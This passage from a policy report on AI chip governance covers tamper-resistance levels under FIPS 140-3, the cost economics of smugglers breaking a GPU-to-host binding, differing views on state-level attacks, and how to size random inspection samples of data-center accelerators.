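| 1 | Production-grade parts with a standard protective coating | Almost no protection from the owner |
| 2 | Signs of tampering remain visible, and the casing hides the workings | An inspector can see that someone opened it |
| 3 | A strong casing that detects tampering at covers and doors and erases unprotected secrets | Opening a cover erases the key, and the rack stops |
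| 4 | Detection and response across the whole casing | Breaking in anywhere erases the key |

At Levels 3 and 4 of FIPS 140-3, every tamper-evident seal must be individually identifiable, so that an owner can't replace a broken seal with an identical one. *FIPS 140-3 vs 140-2* (2024), by the testing laboratory atsec, adds that a Level 3 module must either protect itself against conditions outside its normal operating range or pass tests under those conditions. A Level 4 module must have that protection and also resist deliberately induced faults.

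NIST's standard, *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), covers sensitive but unclassified information and warns that conformance is "not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure". Its examples of adversaries are hackers, political activists and economic competitors, not foreign states. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that proposes sealed modules to protect AI models from theft, notes that the standard wasn't designed with states explicitly in scope and calls for stricter specifications.

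A certificate doesn't establish that the binding would stop even ordinary smugglers. It covers the certified module, which may be only the keyholder, and not the GPU that has to act on the keyholder's answer. It also covers the key's secrecy but not its location. A Level 4 keyholder on a plug-in card could pass every test and still be taken abroad with the accelerators.

NIST also makes the module's operator responsible for ensuring that the protection is sufficient, but a regulator can't leave that judgement to the owner of a governed chip.

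In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with a Level 4 rating, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, although researchers did break an older IBM device. That record is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the makers publish little about how the protection works. These devices are also much easier to seal than a GPU like NVIDIA's B200, which produces up to 1,200 watts of heat. A separate keyholder could be small and cool enough for a similar casing, but the GPU's side of the check would still be inside the hot chip. O'Gara and colleagues suggest regular audits against new FIPS-style standards for AI hardware.

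### When breaking the binding pays

NIST gives the main goal of a security system as making any attack cost more than it could gain. For a binding, this comes down to three quantities. F is the one-time cost of working out an attack, including equipment and ruined samples. The cost of repeating it on each further chip is c. The gain from each freed chip, after buying and shipping it, is v. A smuggler who frees N chips makes

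profit = N(v − c) − F

so the attack pays above F/(v − c) chips. If F is $5 million, v is $20,000 and c is $2,000, that is 5,000,000/18,000, or about 278 chips. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has published real ones for a bound accelerator.

A threshold of 278 chips would deter a small dealer, but it would not have deterred the Florida group, which allegedly delivered 400 A100s, or the owners of the New Jersey consignment, whose baseboards could carry 888 GPUs. The next table shows what happens when a designer makes the attack more expensive.

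| One-time cost F | Cost per chip c | Pays above | Profit on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $2,000 | 278 chips | $175 million |
| $50 million | $2,000 | 2,778 chips | $130 million |
| $5 million | $10,000 | 500 chips | $95 million |
| $5 million | $20,000 | Never | Loss of $5 million |

Multiplying the one-time cost (F) by ten removes about a quarter of the large smuggler's profit, while multiplying the cost per chip (c) by ten removes all of it. With 10,000 chips, each extra dollar per chip adds $10,000 to the smuggler's total cost, while an extra dollar of one-time cost adds just one dollar. Smugglers can also share the one-time cost by selling the finished method to one another.

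This affects which defences are worth paying for. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using a variety of chip designs, so that an attacker who defeats one can free only a fraction of all chips. But a smuggler with enough chips of each design can pay F again for the next one, so variety helps least against the largest operations. Making the attack likely to destroy the chip is more effective. Suppose one attempt in four ruins a $35,000 GPU. For every three GPUs freed, the smuggler then pays $43,000 for four attempts and one ruined GPU, or about $14,300 per freed GPU. The threshold rises from 278 chips to about 880.

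A stolen approval key or a serious firmware flaw has the opposite effect, reducing c almost to zero for every chip at once. Physical protection that costs $30,000 per chip to defeat is then irrelevant.

Existing test methods can hide the difference between F and c. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), a draft from the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives separate points for working out an attack and for repeating it on another unit, but then adds them together. An attack that takes more than a month to work out and less than an hour to repeat gets five points for time, the same as one that takes a week to work out and a week to repeat. On 10,000 chips, the repetitions would take less than 10,000 hours for the first attack and about 400,000 hours for the second.

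ENISA also says that evaluators will often estimate the effort of repeating an attack instead of repeating it. For a binding, that effort is the most important number to measure, so a regulator should ask the test team to try to free ten accelerators and to record the hours, costs and losses for each after the first.

### Resale, hidden tampering and a determined state

How strong the binding must be depends on what the regulator wants it to achieve. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish attackers who spend little and greatly fear being caught, attackers who spend heavily but still want to avoid detection, and attackers who don't care whether they are detected.

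Opportunistic resale belongs to the first group. A dishonest technician or a trader in used parts won't pay for a laboratory, so the binding mainly needs unique keys, signed firmware and a host that can't be moved with the chip. Ansari judges that current techniques can, in principle, handle commercial actors who want to avoid the rules cheaply. Stopping this kind of resale looks achievable once a GPU can check its host at all.

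A binding that can be broken may still be enough if the owner wants to stay hidden and breaking it leaves traces. Ansari recommends this standard and compares it to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs that a country has diverted nuclear material. Petrie and Aarne expect tamper-evident casings to be simpler than self-destructing ones because they probably don't need a battery. They concede that some Cold War seals can apparently be beaten, but think it would be hard to do this to a large share of a data center's accelerators without anyone noticing.

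Their precedent for imperfect but useful checks is less convincing. They say that surprise inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention made cheating harder, but the treaty has no inspection regime of its own, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it. Evidence of tampering is useful only if inspectors have a right to visit and examine the chips. They can't examine a chip that has already left the country, so an owner's failure to produce an accelerator must itself count as evidence.

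A state that openly breaks an agreement doesn't mind leaving traces, so the hardware would have to stop the attack or disable itself before the attack succeeds. Nothing on the market seems reliable enough for this. Petrie and Aarne conclude that states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, though they find the cost per device hard to estimate. They add that NVIDIA doesn't claim its confidential computing, which protects customers' data on its GPUs, can withstand sophisticated physical tampering. O'Gara and colleagues want rigorous tests of secure memory, counters and similar parts before anyone reuses them for governance, because the designers of these parts had other threats in mind. Much of the research on tampering concerns smart cards and other low-power chips, so adapting it to AI hardware may take substantial work.

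The sources disagree about how far a state could scale up an attack. Ansari thinks altering or probing thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible even for a state, and worries more about a backdoor inserted at the factory into a whole production run. Petrie and Aarne think a state might assign thousands of experts to develop an attack and then repeat it routinely on many accelerators. The answer depends on c, which neither paper measures. O'Gara and colleagues report that some laboratory equipment for examining and altering chips is getting cheaper, so c will probably fall as a design ages. A state may also value the chips far above their market price, which raises v.

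*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes a design with thousands of security blocks, which is meant to keep c high even when the attacker is a state. Ansari doubts that such small blocks leave enough room for protection against attackers who measure a chip's power use or disturb its operation.

### Inspecting a sample

Laboratory tests can show that a design works, but not that the accelerators in a data center still match it. Inspectors can test that by checking a random sample. An accelerator counts as wrongly bound if it runs without a host, or with one that the register doesn't list for it. If 1 percent of a large fleet is wrongly bound, checking 300 randomly chosen accelerators has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, because the chance of missing them all is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent.

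An inspection could go like this:

1. After arriving, the inspectors draw 300 accelerators at random from the authority's register, including spares and any that have stopped reporting.
2. They connect to each one directly, send it a new random number, and compare its signature, binding record and host with the register.
3. They install it in a test host that they brought with them, where it should refuse to run.
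4. They count any accelerator that the owner can't produce as a failure until it turns up. Petrie and Aarne expect cheating owners to report a few altered devices as "lost".
5. They send a few accelerators to a laboratory, which looks for physical changes.

At 15 minutes per accelerator, two inspectors would need about a week. Checking all 288 GPUs in four racks would be quicker but far less effective. If every GPU in one of 100 racks is wrongly bound, a check of four racks has only a 4 percent chance of including that rack. Checking one GPU in each of the 100 racks would be certain to find it.

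The chance of detection also depends on how reliable each check is. If a check detects only half of the wrongly bound accelerators tested, inspectors who sample 300 accelerators have a 78 percent chance of finding a wrongly bound one, and they need to sample about 600 to get back to 95 percent.

If inspectors check 300 accelerators in a fleet of 100,000 and find nothing wrong, just under 1,000 could still be wrongly bound, several times the illustrative break-even number of 278. To have a 95 percent chance of catching a smuggler who frees only 278, they would have to check about 1,070. In a fleet of 10,000, checking about 107 would be enough, because 278 is a much larger share of the fleet. Regulators should therefore base the sample size on the smallest diversion that would be profitable, instead of checking a fixed percentage everywhere.

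Laboratory examinations can't cover nearly as many accelerators. If each examination destroys a $35,000 accelerator, ten examinations cost $350,000, and they have a 95 percent chance of finding a physical change only if about a quarter of the fleet has it. The laboratory should examine the accelerators that looked suspicious in the earlier steps, plus a few chosen at random so that an owner can't be sure a well-hidden change will escape detection.
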